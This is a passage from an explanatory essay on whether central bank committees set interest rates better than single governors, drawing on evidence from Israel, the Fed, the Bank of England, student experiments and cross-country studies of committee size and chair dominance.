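Inflation was also calmer after 2010, which gave the committee less to respond to. To allow for this, Ruge-Murcia and Riboni estimated how their model committee would have responded to the inflation and unemployment of 1995 to 2010. It would have left the rate unchanged 57% of the time, compared with 40% for the real governors. On these figures, the committee accounts for about 17 points of the 32-point increase, and calmer conditions account for most of the rest. The 17 points may be an overestimate, because the same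 type of model predicted too many unchanged rates at all five of the other central banks.

In the reverse estimate, a single governor setting the rate after 2010 would have left it unchanged only 2% of the time. Israel's real governors had left it unchanged 20 times as often. The estimate isn't much use, because the model governor again has no reason to be cautious.

By 2015 the committee had another reason to leave the rate unchanged, because it had already fallen to 0.1%, which Ruge-Murcia and Riboni treat as effectively its lower limit. The rate stayed there for the last nine decisions in the study. Without those nine, the share of unchanged decisions under the new law falls from 72% to about 67%, which is still far above 40%.

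The Israeli evidence suggests that the committee made the central bank more cautious, though probably by less than the raw figures imply. It reveals little about speed, because a central bank that changes its rate less often may be reacting late to lasting shocks or rightly ignoring noise. To tell which, researchers would need to know when each shock arrived and how long it would last. Blinder and Morgan knew this because they had created the shocks themselves. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni say their results can't show whether the added inertia was good for Israel.

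Caution could also do harm that is harder to see, because the committee may miss evidence that would have justified a change. Gai cites research suggesting that a strong default, like the near-unanimity rule in Persico's model, gives members less incentive to gather and study information, especially if the decision is complex.

### Emergencies

In an emergency, the need for broad agreement should matter less. Suppose bad news makes all five members in the earlier example want a rate two points lower. They could not agree to change a rate that was already between 1.25% and 2%, but the current rate of 3.5% is far above that range, so four members will vote to cut it to 2%. A governor with the median member's views would have cut it further, to 1.5%. The bigger concern is how quickly the committee's members can meet.

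In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the FOMC cut its interest rate by one and a half percentage points in twelve days. Its chair, Jerome Powell, had said on Friday 28 February that the Fed was prepared to act. The following Tuesday, 3 March, the committee announced a half-point cut, two weeks before its next scheduled meeting. It met again on Sunday 15 March and announced a full-point cut that day, to between 0% and 0.25%. It made the second cut even though one member, Loretta Mester, dissented because she wanted a cut of half a point.

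Canada's governor could lawfully have acted alone, but the Bank of Canada was no faster overall. It cut by half a point at a scheduled meeting on 4 March, then by half a point at each of two unscheduled times, on 13 and 27 March. The last cut brought its rate to 0.25%, twelve days after the Fed had reached the bottom of its own range. This isn't a clean comparison between a governor and a committee, because Canada's economy faced different pressures, including a collapse in oil prices, and the Bank's Governing Council normally decided by consensus.

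The 2008 financial crisis allows a closer comparison. Fischer, who still decided alone, cut Israel's rate by half a point on 7 October, outside the normal schedule. The next day, the Fed, the ECB, the Bank of England and three other central banks announced cuts together, all but one by half a point. Each committee had to reach its own decision and coordinate with the others.

Single governors can act at short notice, but they don't necessarily do so often. Israel made only seven extra rate changes between its monthly decisions in the 21 years of the study. The largest that Ruge-Murcia and Riboni mention was a rise of 1.5 percentage points on 9 June 2002. A governor also depends on staff. In April 2001, the governor of the Bank of Israel had to postpone a decision because industrial action at the bank stopped the necessary information from being collected.

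A committee can also give its chair some authority in advance, so that policy can change before the members are able to meet. The FOMC's standing instructions allow the chair to order a limited change in policy between meetings in exceptional circumstances. The change has to be consistent with what the committee discussed and decided at its last meeting, and the chair must consult the other members first whenever feasible. In March 2020 the full FOMC voted on both cuts, one of which was a full percentage point and would have been hard to describe as limited.

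Speed is also of little use if the person in charge can't cope. In 1931 Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, had a mental breakdown during a crisis over the value of the pound. Gai considers the breakdown an important factor in the Bank's indecision.

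## Do countries with committees get better results?

Israel's committee changed interest rates less often than its governors had, but this would help Israelis only if inflation and employment ended up closer to where they should be. Economists have looked for such benefits by comparing countries and by studying how committee members voted. The cross-country studies mostly test whether the number of decision-makers matters, which is a slightly different question from whether a committee does better than a single governor.

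### What a fair test would need

Two hypothetical countries have similar incomes, equally independent central banks and the same inflation target. Each starts with a single governor, and inflation typically misses the target by 1.5 percentage points. One country switches to a committee and its typical miss falls to 1 point, while the other keeps its governor and its miss falls to 1.2 points. Calmer conditions presumably explain the 0.3-point improvement common to both countries, which leaves 0.2 points to attribute to the committee.

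Comparing how results changed in a country that adopted a committee and one that kept a single governor isolates the committee's effect only if both faced the same shocks and the first changed nothing else. Governments rarely introduce a committee on its own, and Britain, India and New Zealand each did so alongside another reform. For India, the comparison would require an otherwise identical country that adopted an inflation target in 2016 but left the decision with its governor.

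Britain and New Zealand in the early 2000s may be the closest to a matched pair. Both were fairly rich countries with independent central banks and inflation targets, but Britain had a committee of nine and New Zealand a single governor. Erhart, Lehment and Vasquez Paz (2010), in *Monetary policy committee size and inflation volatility*, measured how far inflation strayed from its own trend between 2000 and 2005. The standard deviation was 0.49 percentage points in Britain, 0.50 in New Zealand, and 0.50 in the United States, which had twelve voters. This is evidence against a large advantage for committees, but six years contain few separate shocks, and New Zealand's may have been easier to handle. Its governor also had advisers.

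Committees of different sizes are no easier to compare, because countries don't choose the size at random. Berger, Nitsch and Lybek (2007), in *Central Bank Boards around the World*, examined the boards that set policy in 84 countries, leaving out central banks where the governor decided alone. Boards tended to be larger in countries with larger populations, stronger democratic institutions or floating exchange rates, and at central banks with more staff. Any of these characteristics might affect inflation, whoever sets the interest rate. For example, a country that fixes its exchange rate to another country's currency largely has to follow the other country's interest rates, so its committee has little to decide.

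Researchers who study inflation targets face a similar difficulty. Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel (2007), in *Does Inflation Targeting Make a Difference?*, point out that countries choose whether to adopt a target, so the target may not have caused the lower inflation in countries that adopted one. A government determined to keep inflation low might adopt a target, make its central bank independent and set up a committee, but its determination could be the main reason inflation stays low.

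### Fewer than five members

Erhart and colleagues set out to test a suggestion from Anne Sibert's review, *Central Banking by Committee*, that the ideal committee may not have many more than five members. Sibert drew on research on groups in general, much of it from social psychology. Maier describes a typical experiment from 1958. The experimenter gave 24 groups of two to seven students some problems to discuss, then asked the students whether their group was too large or too small. Groups of five got the best ratings.

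Erhart and colleagues compared the volatility of inflation across 75 countries, grouped by whether they had fewer than five, exactly five or more than five decision-makers. They measured volatility as ln(1 + SD), where SD is the standard deviation of a country's inflation around its trend. Taking the log stops a few extreme countries from dominating the results. The comparison controlled for average inflation, income per head and openness to trade.

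Countries with fewer than five decision-makers had volatility 0.376 higher on this scale than countries with five. For the middle country in the sample, that would mean a rise in the standard deviation from 0.93 points to about 1.8. Volatility was also 0.218 higher in countries with more than five decision-makers than in those with five, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Erhart and colleagues mark the result for small committees as significant at the 5% level, but it reaches that level only in a one-sided test. The t-statistic is 1.948, which gives a two-sided p-value of just under 0.06. For the middle country, the plausible change in standard deviation ranges from no increase to more than a tripling.

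The estimate also depends on very few countries. The paper lists nine with exactly five members, including Ecuador, Moldova and Saudi Arabia, and ten with fewer than five. Without any adjustment, the nine had an average standard deviation of 1.13 points and the ten had 0.95, so the smaller bodies look slightly better. They look worse only after the adjustment for average inflation and income. Adjusting is reasonable, since high inflation is usually volatile too, but it can mislead if the people setting the rate are responsible for both the high inflation and the volatility. The size categories also don't help much to explain volatility across the whole sample. When Erhart and colleagues replaced them with a measure of population, the model fitted just as well.

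The sample includes single governors, although the paper describes it as countries that have adopted committees. Six of the ten smallest "committees" have one member: Aruba, Israel, Madagascar, Malta, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea. The main finding therefore mixes single governors with committees of three or four, such as those of Switzerland and Denmark. In the study's only direct test of single governors against committees, Erhart and colleagues found that having a single central banker made no significant difference by itself. But with only six single governors, whose countries' standard deviations ranged from 0.50 to 2.27 points, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

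### Does inflation rise again in larger committees?

In *Too Many Cooks?*, Berger and Nitsch (2010) followed 33 central banks from 1960 to 2006 and related the legal size of each decision-making body to inflation in the following year. Their sample includes few single governors, and they ignored informal advisers, so a governor who consulted a committee still counted as one person.

Berger and Nitsch used inflation/(1 + inflation) instead of ordinary inflation, again to limit the influence of extreme cases. On this scale, 8% inflation becomes about 7% and 1,000% becomes 91%. Their simplest model is

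next year's inflation = b × size + c × size² + country effect + year effect

The country effect controls for everything about a country that never changes, and the year effect controls for worldwide events such as oil shocks. The regression therefore compares each country with itself when its committee was larger or smaller. The estimate of b is −0.0138 and that of c is 0.0014. With these estimates, inflation is lowest at 0.0138/(2 × 0.0014), or about five members.

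Berger and Nitsch also compared countries with one another, dropping the country effects and controlling for income, trade, central bank independence and other factors. In this comparison, the best committee size was nine. They concluded that committees of about five to nine members do best, but their two models give considerably different estimates of a committee's effect. The table uses their coefficients to show how bodies of different sizes differ from a single decision-maker, in percentage points on their inflation scale.

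| Number of members | Each country compared with itself | Countries compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.2 | −7.8 |
| 9 | +0.2 | −10.2 |
| 12 | +4.8 | −8.5 |

In the first model, a committee of nine, like the Bank of England's, does no better than a single governor, and one of twelve, like the FOMC, does much worse. In the second, both have far lower inflation than a single governor. Berger and Nitsch rightly warn against reading the figures too literally. The ten-point gap is too large to be a believable effect of committee size, and probably reflects other differences between countries that the controls missed.

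The first model controls for fixed differences between countries, but its estimates depend on the few countries whose committees changed size. Brazil's committee fluctuated most, and it shrank from as many as 26 members to nine in the late 1980s, around the time the country had some of the highest inflation in the world. Berger and Nitsch describe Britain's 1997 reform as taking interest rate decisions from the governor, but the Chancellor had made them. If a country's inflation falls after its government stops setting interest rates, the fall can appear in this kind of model as an effect of the new committee's size.

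The estimated best size also varies. An earlier version, Berger and Nitsch's *Too many Cooks?*, used data to 2000 and put it at seven to ten members. When they counted the members actually in office instead of the number set by law, the estimates ranged from three to eight. The curved shape is more consistent, and it appears for both the level and the variability of inflation. But few of the central banks had a single decision-maker, so the curve's value at one member depends heavily on the curve fitting well there.

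The euro area doesn't fit the curve. In Erhart and colleagues' data, its Governing Council had 18 members, yet the euro area had the least volatile inflation of all 75 cases. This may have little to do with the council, since inflation averaged over a dozen countries is bound to be steadier than inflation in one.

Both studies measure only inflation, whereas the student experiments also scored unemployment. A central bank that kept prices stable by allowing higher unemployment would therefore do very well in these comparisons.

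### Would the members have done better alone?

Studying a committee's own records avoids many of these problems, because the members all face the same economy under the same law. If the Bank of England's committee sets its rate at 3.75% and four members wanted 3.5%, researchers can in principle ask which rate would have been better.

Comparing the error of a committee's average rate with the average error of its members is worthless, because the average rate always has the smaller squared error when members disagree. Suppose three members want rates of 3%, 4% and 5%, and the right rate turns out to be 4.5%. Their squared errors are 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25, an average of about 0.92. The average of their rates is 4%, which has a squared error of only 0.25. The squared error of an average always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their choices, so the result holds whatever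 the right rate is and however foolish the members are. A useful comparison has to be with a particular person who might have been governor, such as the chair.

That comparison requires researchers to do three things. They must decide what the right rate was, which usually means trusting a model of the economy. They must assume that members vote for the rate they would have chosen alone, although a member may compromise, or may defer to colleagues on a question she would have had to research herself if she were deciding alone. And they must estimate how the economy would have developed under a different rate, since a different rate in January changes the economy that the members discuss in March.

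The last assumption is especially hard to avoid. If each point on the policy rate lowers inflation by half a point, a quarter-point disagreement changes inflation by about 0.12 points. British inflation in the calm years after 2000 had a standard deviation of 0.49 points around its trend, so it would take about sixty separate episodes to distinguish a difference that small from ordinary variation. Each decision takes up to two years to work, so sixty episodes that don't overlap would take more than a century.

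The FOMC's decisions also differ little from its chair's choices. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, used transcripts of meetings from 1966 to 1990 to record which policy each member preferred. They report that the chair's preferred change passed almost one-for-one into the final decision. Even if we knew the right rate for each meeting, this record would offer few chances to see whether the committee improved on its chair's choice.

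An easier question is whether a committee changes interest rates as often as its members want to. *The behaviour of the MPC*, a Bank of England paper, found that the committee was as active as its individual members, and concluded that the committee structure did not seem to explain why the Bank so often left the rate unchanged. This seems to conflict with the evidence from Israel, though the two comparisons differ. Members in London always voted from the rate that the committee had set. A member who wanted a cut and lost might vote for the same cut at the next three meetings, whereas a governor with the same views would have cut once and stopped. But a member who might have moved boldly alone could have become more cautious after hearing eight colleagues.

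### An estimate from the Bank of England's votes

*Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014) comes closest to testing whether the Bank of England's committee did better than its individual members. It covers 142 meetings from June 1997 to March 2009, 64% of which had at least one dissent. It treats each meeting as a choice between a higher and a lower rate, one of which was right. In the model, members share a view of how likely the higher rate is to be right. Each member also has a private assessment, and some members' assessments are more accurate than others'.

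Nobody observes which rate was right, so Hansen and colleagues infer it from the pattern of votes, with help from a Reuters survey of economists before each meeting. A hawk votes for the higher rate more often in all conditions, while a more accurate member votes for it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. This difference lets the researchers estimate hawkishness and accuracy separately.

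Internal members, who are executives of the Bank, were more accurate than the external members appointed from outside. They also seemed more hawkish. By these estimates, an internal member votes for the higher rate once it seems about 35% likely to be right, while an external member waits until about 66%. But this gap in hawkishness nearly disappears if we assume that members vote strategically, considering only cases where their own vote would be decisive. The gap in accuracy does not depend on whether members vote strategically.

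Hansen and colleagues then simulated decisions in the most uncertain conditions, when each rate is equally likely to be right. A single internal member picks the right rate about 90% of the time. A committee of five internal members is about nine percentage points more accurate, and adding four more members raises accuracy by only one to three points. Increasing the size of the committee helps more when the members are external, because each is less accurate alone, and a committee of nine external members is right 95% of the time. Blinder and Morgan (2008) found that groups of eight students did only slightly better than groups of four.

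The nine-point gain comes partly from the method. Hansen and colleagues assume that members' private assessments err independently. By Condorcet's arithmetic, if five independent voters are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99.1% of the time, also a gain of nine points. So Hansen and colleagues estimate how accurate the members were, then calculate how much more accurate a committee should be. This doesn't show that inflation came closer to the target. If misleading data pushed nearly everyone towards the wrong rate, the members would agree with one another, and the model would probably count their decision as right.

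Unlike in the student experiments, the single decision-maker in the simulation has advisers, because the votes come from people who had already heard the committee's discussion. Hansen and colleagues explain that taking members out of the simulation is therefore like removing their votes but leaving them in the room. They found that members' assessments still differed after long discussion, and concluded that giving everyone a vote has advantages over a governor with an advisory committee. But a governor who followed the majority of the advisers would get the same gain.

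The gain of nine percentage points is also specific to the hardest meetings. When the data clearly favour one rate, a single member is likely to get it right too. In the hardest meetings, the gain amounts to one more correct decision in about every eleven, and the two rates being considered were often only a quarter point apart.

### What the field evidence can support

The cross-country evidence weakly suggests that at least about five people should set interest rates. Neither that evidence nor the simulated votes from the Bank of England give a good reason to have many more than five. None of this evidence reliably shows that a country with a competent, independent governor would get better inflation results by switching to a committee.

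These studies also don't show that switching to a committee would be useless, because they would have missed a moderate benefit. In the Princeton experiment, groups lost about a fifth fewer points than individuals. If a committee reduced the volatility of inflation by a fifth, the standard deviation for the middle country in Erhart and colleagues' sample would fall from 0.93 points to 0.74. On their scale, that is a difference of 0.10, about half the standard error of their estimate for small committees. To detect it reliably, they would have needed about fifteen times as much data, or more than a thousand countries.

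The experiments can't fill this gap. They measured the benefit of a group precisely, but they compared groups with whichever students took part. A government chooses its governor from a few experienced candidates, and may choose well or badly. How much a committee would improve on that governor depends on how good the choice was, which the experiments could not measure.

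## Does a committee still help when its chair dominates?

Mistakes can cancel out on a committee only if several people influence the decision. If the chair always prevails, the other members are in effect advisers, and the country has something close to a single governor. Most chairs of monetary policy committees have more influence than their one vote gives them. How much a committee adds depends on how much influence the chair has and on what the other members can do when the chair is wrong.

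### The Berkeley experiment

The student groups at Princeton had no leader. Blinder and Morgan ran their game again at Berkeley, with 252 students in 42 sessions, to find out whether a leader would help. Groups had four students in half the sessions and eight in the other half, and about half the groups of each size had a leader. Students played twelve games alone, then twelve as a group, then twelve more alone, with the same economy and scoring as at Princeton.

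The leader was the member who had scored highest in the first spell of playing alone. Leaders had scored on average 10.8 points more than the other members in that spell. They ran the discussion, entered the group's decision and broke ties. They also earned double points during group play, which gave them a larger stake in the result.

| Type of group | Sessions | First spell alone | As a group | Second spell alone |
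|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, no leader | 10 | 78.4 | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| Four, with leader | 11 | 75.5 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Eight, no leader | 10 | 76.8 | 87.1 | 85.1 |
| Eight, with leader | 11 | 78.2 | 88.4 | 84.9 |

Groups averaged 86.6 points and individuals 81.1, a wider gap than at Princeton. Both took about 3.3 quarters to respond to the shock. As at Princeton, practice accounts for some of the gap. In their second spell of playing alone, the students averaged about 85, only about 2 points below the groups.

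Leaders made no measurable difference. After adjusting for members' ability, groups with a leader scored 0.16 points lower than groups without one (standard error 0.74). The plausible range runs from about 1.6 points worse to 1.3 points better, so the experiment rules out a large effect from this kind of leader. Groups with leaders were also no faster and no more likely to move the interest rate in the right direction.

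The leaders may just have been lucky in the first spell. Blinder and Morgan reject this explanation because students' scores in the two solo spells had a correlation of 0.45, so some of the differences in skill were real. But with a correlation that low, luck probably accounted for much of the leaders' lead. If scores were equally spread out in both spells, a student 10.8 points ahead in the first would, on average, be only about 5 points ahead in the second. The group's average ability also predicted its score better than the leader's ability did.

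Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four, or 1.3 points more after adjusting for average ability. Larger groups are also more likely to include a very good player, and adjusting for the best member's score as well reduces the difference to 1.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

The larger groups made slightly fewer rate changes, 0.27 fewer in a game where about 2.25 was normal. Blinder and Morgan offer this as a partial explanation for the larger groups' higher scores. Each change carried a half-point penalty, so making fewer changes directly added only about 0.13 points. It can explain more of the difference only if it also kept the economy closer to its targets.

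### Why student leaders reveal little about real chairs

The Berkeley leaders had almost no power to dominate. Each had one vote, and ties were rare, so a leader who disagreed with most of the group usually lost. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to put the best player in charge of the discussion, not what happens when a chair can impose a decision on everyone else.

Even the effect of leading a discussion may have been hard to detect, because some appointed leaders may have been passive and confident students may have taken charge of groups with no official leader. Blinder and Morgan did not measure how much anyone actually led.

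A real chair may also have to broker a compromise between hawks and doves or take charge in a financial crisis, and the students faced neither task. Ninety minutes was too short for a leader to earn the others' trust, and high scores alone don't make someone good at drawing out quiet colleagues.

The students also had no careers at stake. They could contradict their leader and leave afterwards, whereas a central banker who opposes the chair may have to work with him or her for years. Blinder and Morgan conclude that a committee whose leader is only slightly more important than the other members may work as well as one with a more prominent leader. That conclusion is reasonable for the technical part of the job, but they did not test a committee with a truly dominant chair.

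### How much weight does a chair have?

Arthur Burns, who chaired the FOMC from 1970 to 1978, is the chair whose influence economists have tried hardest to measure. Henry Chappell, Rob Roy McGregor and Todd Vermilyea compared the committee's decisions with the policies its members wanted. Claussen, Matsen and colleagues (2011) report in *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance* that the comparison showed Burns's opinion counting about as much as those of the other 18 members combined. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia cite the same research for a voting weight of 40% to 50%.

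A committee can still reduce mistakes when its chair has half the weight. Suppose the chair has weight w and n other members share the rest equally. If everyone is equally accurate, the variance of the committee's error, as a fraction of one member's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ) × [w² + (1 − w)²/n]

where ρ is again the correlation between members' errors. The table applies this to a committee of twelve.

| Chair's weight | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
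|---|---|---|
| One-twelfth (equal weights) | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a committee with equal weights removes 46% of the error variance, and one whose chair has half the weight still removes 36%. Most of the benefit disappears only when the chair's weight is well above Burns's. But the calculation assumes that members form their own views first. If they shift towards the chair's view before they speak, their errors become more alike and the committee removes less of the variance.

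Voting records also suggest that chairs are powerful. Claussen and colleagues counted votes at three central banks up to the spring of 2010.

| Central bank | Meetings | Meetings with a dissent | Times the chair lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, from 1997 | 157 | 93 (59%) | 2 |
| Bank of Japan, from 1998 | 201 | 97 (48%) | 0 |
| Sweden's Riksbank, from 1999 | 98 | 33 (34%) | 0 |

Arthur Burns and Alan Greenspan never lost a vote as chairs of the Federal Open Market Committee. Mervyn King lost two at the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, the only defeats of a chair that Claussen and colleagues knew of anywhere. In the Bank of England committee's early years, members other than the governor dissented 16.6% of the time. A governor who dissented that often would have lost about 26 of the 157 votes.

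A chair can win every vote without getting the policy he or she wants. Suppose the interest rate is 3%, the median member wants 3.5% and the chair wants 4%. If the committee can only accept the chair's proposal or keep the current rate, the chair can propose 4% and it will pass, because the median member likes 4% as much as 3%. If the median member can make a counter-proposal, the chair's proposal still passes, but the chair has to offer something closer to 3.5%.

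Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue that the Fed chair's proposals pass because the chair designs them to pass. In the version of their model that best fits the FOMC's decisions, the median member has some chance to make a counter-proposal, so the chair has more influence than other members but not complete control.

### Disagreement inside the FOMC

Howes and colleagues used transcripts of 268 FOMC meetings, each with about 18 participants, to record what members wanted. At least two research assistants read each transcript, and the researchers then made the final classifications. The study stops in 1990 because Greenspan's decision in 1993 to publish the transcripts changed how members spoke.

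When the chair wanted a rate change that was one percentage point larger, the committee's decision was typically more than 0.8 points larger. The corresponding figure was about half as large for the other governors and smaller still for the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. Those presidents take turns voting, but a president's views were not significantly closer to the decision when that president had a vote.

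These figures measure how closely decisions matched each person's views, not how much influence each person had. Everyone was responding to the same economy, so even a member the others ignored would often have wanted what the committee chose. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia also object that chairs may already have adjusted the policies they supported at meetings to what colleagues would accept. A chair who compromised beforehand would look like one who always got his way. The transcripts are good evidence that the chair mattered most, but they can't show how much the chair had already conceded.

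Members seem to have disagreed more than their votes suggested. About 18% of participants still wanted a rate at least a quarter point away from the one chosen, but only 8% of votes were dissents. Even a member who wanted a rate a full percentage point away was only about 6 percentage points more likely to dissent.

Who chaired the committee made more difference. Members were about 5 percentage points more likely to dissent under Paul Volcker and Greenspan than under William McChesney Martin, Burns's predecessor, and almost 12 points more likely under William Miller, who served briefly between Burns and Volcker.

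Members may have kept quiet because dissenting reduced their influence. Howes and colleagues found that the link between a member's views and the committee's decisions was almost 20% weaker for each dissent the member had made in the previous four meetings. They interpret this as a punishment, but they acknowledge that the loss of influence may have come first, because a member may dissent after realizing that the committee will keep moving the other way.

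Researchers could separate these explanations by studying dissents that have little to do with the state of the argument. FOMC members voted in alphabetical order, and research that Claussen and colleagues cite found that early voters were more likely to dissent. If members also lost influence after dissents caused partly by voting early, punishment would be the more likely explanation.

The disagreements that members kept out of the vote might have helped the chair. Howes and colleagues estimate that hawks and doves raised their preferred rates by nearly the same amount for each extra point of forecast inflation, 1.69 points for hawks and 1.60 for doves. Their differences over how monetary policy works mattered more, and this is a factual question that a colleague may understand better than the chair.

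### An overconfident chair

Claussen and colleagues suggest that giving the chair's colleagues a vote might add something beyond their advice, because people tend to be overconfident in their own judgement. In their model, each person has an estimate of the right interest rate and treats it as k times as reliable as it really is. If k is 1, members who share their estimates all reach the same conclusion and a vote adds nothing, but if k is above 1, they still disagree after hearing the same evidence.

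A person who hears n other estimates prefers the rate

(k × own estimate + sum of the others)/(n + k)

Suppose a governor and his four advisers are equally accurate, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. If he gives his own estimate four times the weight he gives each adviser's, it gets half the total weight, when a fifth would be right. The variance of the error in the weighted average is then 0.31 times that of a single estimate, compared with 0.20 if he weighted all five equally.

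If all five can vote, and all are just as overconfident as the governor, the variance of the median vote is about 0.21. Each member leans too far towards his or her own estimate, but in different directions. With k at 10, the variance is 0.53 for the governor and about 0.24 for the committee. This governor, unlike the students who played alone, hears the same four colleagues, so the committee's advantage here comes from the vote itself.

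The result of the calculation depends on its assumptions. Shared errors would reduce the committee's advantage, and nobody knows how overconfident central bankers are. Claussen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested them directly, so they relied on research into other professions and on a survey in which members of the Riksbank's board reported that colleagues had little influence on their judgement.

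### When can colleagues restrain the chair?

In the full model, the chair has two advantages. The chair hears from the central bank's staff, while the other members hear only the chair's conclusion, and the chair makes the proposal they vote on. If a majority rejects it, the committee adopts the median member's rate. But members who vote the chair down face a penalty, θ, because a public defeat may damage the bank's credibility or make it harder for them to work together.

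The median member votes against the chair only if the squared gap between the proposed rate and the member's preferred rate is greater than θ. The chair can therefore get any rate within √θ of the median member's preferred rate. A chair who wants a rate outside that range proposes the closest one that the median member will accept.

Suppose the median member wants a rate of 4% and the committee will accept a proposal up to a quarter point away (√θ = 0.25). A chair who wants 4.2% gets it, but one who wants 5% has to propose 4.25%. The chair wins the vote in both cases, but in the second the other members have kept the rate three-quarters of a point below the chair's preference. Claussen and colleagues see this as a committee's main purpose, to insure the country against a chair who is badly wrong.

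The committee doesn't protect against small mistakes by the chair. If the chair's preferred rate is always a quarter point too low and the median member's is right, nobody in this example ever corrects the chair. Colleagues also tolerate a wider gap when opposing the chair has worse consequences. Most FOMC members showed that they would tolerate a gap of at least a quarter point when they gave way to Greenspan in February 1994. If dissenters also lose influence later, members have another reason to put up with a chair they think is wrong.

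Other members don't help when they share the chair's mistake, and they can also make the decision worse. A chair with better information will sometimes be right to want an unusual rate, but the others will still pull the decision towards the median.

Because of this last risk, simple majority voting is not the best arrangement in the model. Claussen and colleagues simulated committees with different degrees of overconfidence and found that the chair should usually have some extra power, but not complete control. The chair's power should increase with the size of the staff and decrease with the number of other committee members. An extremely overconfident chair should have very little power, because such a chair ignores the staff and so gains almost nothing from them.

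Petra Gerlach-Kristen reached the opposite conclusion with a 2008 model, in which committees with very influential chairs set worse interest rates than individualistic ones. In her model, members disagree because they misunderstand one another, not because they are overconfident. The case for a strong chair therefore depends on why members disagree, and voting records don't show the reason.

Central banks could weaken the case for a strong chair by giving every member the same access to staff. The obvious way to do this is to make all the members full-time central bank employees, which would leave them better informed. But Claussen and colleagues point out that members might be less willing to vote against the chair if the chair could affect their careers.

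If committees mainly provide insurance against disastrous decisions, their benefits will be hard to see in average results. Claussen and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Christina and David Romer, which found that FOMC members' own judgement had added nothing to the staff's forecasts. Such a committee could still be worth having if it stopped one disastrous decision in twenty years. Cross-country comparisons covering only a few years would probably miss that benefit.

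### Recent votes at the Federal Reserve

Howes and colleagues predict that chairs who are about to leave will face more dissent, because they have little time left to punish it. Four members dissented in April 2026, at Jerome Powell's last scheduled meeting as chair. This fits the prediction, but it was only one meeting, and the dissenters disagreed with one another. Gioino reports that Stephen Miran wanted a rate cut, while the presidents of three regional banks objected to a signal that cuts were coming. The three dissents at Kevin Warsh's second meeting as chair fit the prediction less well, because he still had plenty of time to punish dissent.

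The direction of the dissents matters as well as their number. A chair is more vulnerable when all the opposition is on one side. When some members want a higher rate and others a lower one, a chair in the middle is hard to defeat because the two sides can't combine. Powell had also been in this position in October 2025, when Miran wanted a larger cut and Jeff Schmid, the president of the Kansas City Fed, wanted none.

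Warsh's two opponents in October 2026, Fed governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack, both wanted to raise interest rates. According to Gioino, a governor and a regional president had not dissented in the same direction since October 1992, and Cook had not dissented since joining the board in 2022. Still, the two would have needed five more votes for a majority of the twelve voters.

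The 10–2 result doesn't show how much control Warsh has. He may have persuaded his colleagues to wait, or he may have proposed waiting because he knew most of them already wanted to. Before the meeting, traders put the chance of an interest rate rise in December at 78%. If the rise comes, the vote alone won't show whether Warsh persuaded the committee or went along with it.

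## How do monetary policy committees fail?

A committee can restrain a badly mistaken chair only if the other members notice the mistake and can safely vote against it. In 2021, the members of several leading committees all failed to see that high inflation would last. In Turkey, a committee also set interest rates, but the president kept replacing officials until rates moved the way he wanted. Adding more members of the same kind would have helped little in either case.

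### The late response to inflation

Prices started rising quickly in 2021 as economies reopened after the pandemic. Most central bankers in rich countries expected the surge to fade by itself and kept their interest rates close to zero. The table shows the month in which each of five central banks first raised rates and the latest annual inflation figure it had at the time.

| Central bank | First rise | Latest inflation figure |
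|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | December 2021 | 5.1% |
| Bank of Canada | March 2022 | 5.1% |
| Federal Reserve | March 2022 | 7.9% |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | May 2022 | 5.1% |
| European Central Bank | July 2022 | 8.6% |

All five aimed for inflation of about 2%, or 2% to 3% in Australia. Canada waited about as long as the others, but its Governing Council decides by consensus in practice, so its record can't show whether a true single governor would have acted sooner.

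In December 2021, 18 FOMC participants forecast inflation for 2022 on the Fed's preferred measure, and all 18 forecasts were too low. The highest was 3.2%, and the outcome was above 5%. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side, all 18 would have missed in the same direction about once in 130,000 attempts. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed up energy and food prices and explains part of the miss, but voting can't correct for a shock that surprises everyone. There was also no warning in the votes, since nobody on the FOMC dissented in 2021.

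Committee members who rely on the same forecast also share its flaws. In April 2024, Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, published a review of forecasting at the Bank of England. He found that the software was outdated and that staff used their own judgement to make up for serious shortcomings in the main economic model. This left them little capacity to work out what would happen if the main forecast was wrong, and he recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios. A House of Lords committee had been harsher in November 2023, when it blamed the Bank's errors partly on a lack of intellectual diversity.

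The Bank's defenders reply that almost everyone else was wrong too. Bernanke agreed that other central banks and private forecasters in Britain had also become much less accurate. This is a good defence against the charge that the Bank was unusually incompetent, but it does little to support the case for committees, because a country appoints nine people, some from outside the Bank, in the hope that they will improve on the common view. Outside forecasters also used the same official statistics and similar models, and many took the Bank's own forecast as a guide, so their agreement added little independent evidence.

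At least one member of the Bank of England's committee, its chief economist Andy Haldane, warned in a February 2021 speech that inflation might prove hard to control. In May and June he voted to scale back the Bank's bond purchases, which were supporting the economy, and lost 8–1 both times. Still, a committee that always followed its lone dissenter would make many bad decisions, and nobody could have been sure in June 2021 that Haldane was right. Following his advice would also have prevented only part of the inflation, because it peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, sixteen months after his last vote, which was too soon for a tighter policy to have had its full effect.

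### Weak challenge in Australia

Members may also agree because they lack the knowledge, or the nerve, to question the officials who did the research. Until 2025 the board of the Reserve Bank of Australia consisted of the governor, the deputy governor, the head of the Treasury and six part-time outside members. Gai described a tendency to appoint "captains of society" with little regard for their expertise in economics. He thought that the bank's officials and the Treasury's representative held the balance of power, and that many members stayed too long, at ten to fifteen years.

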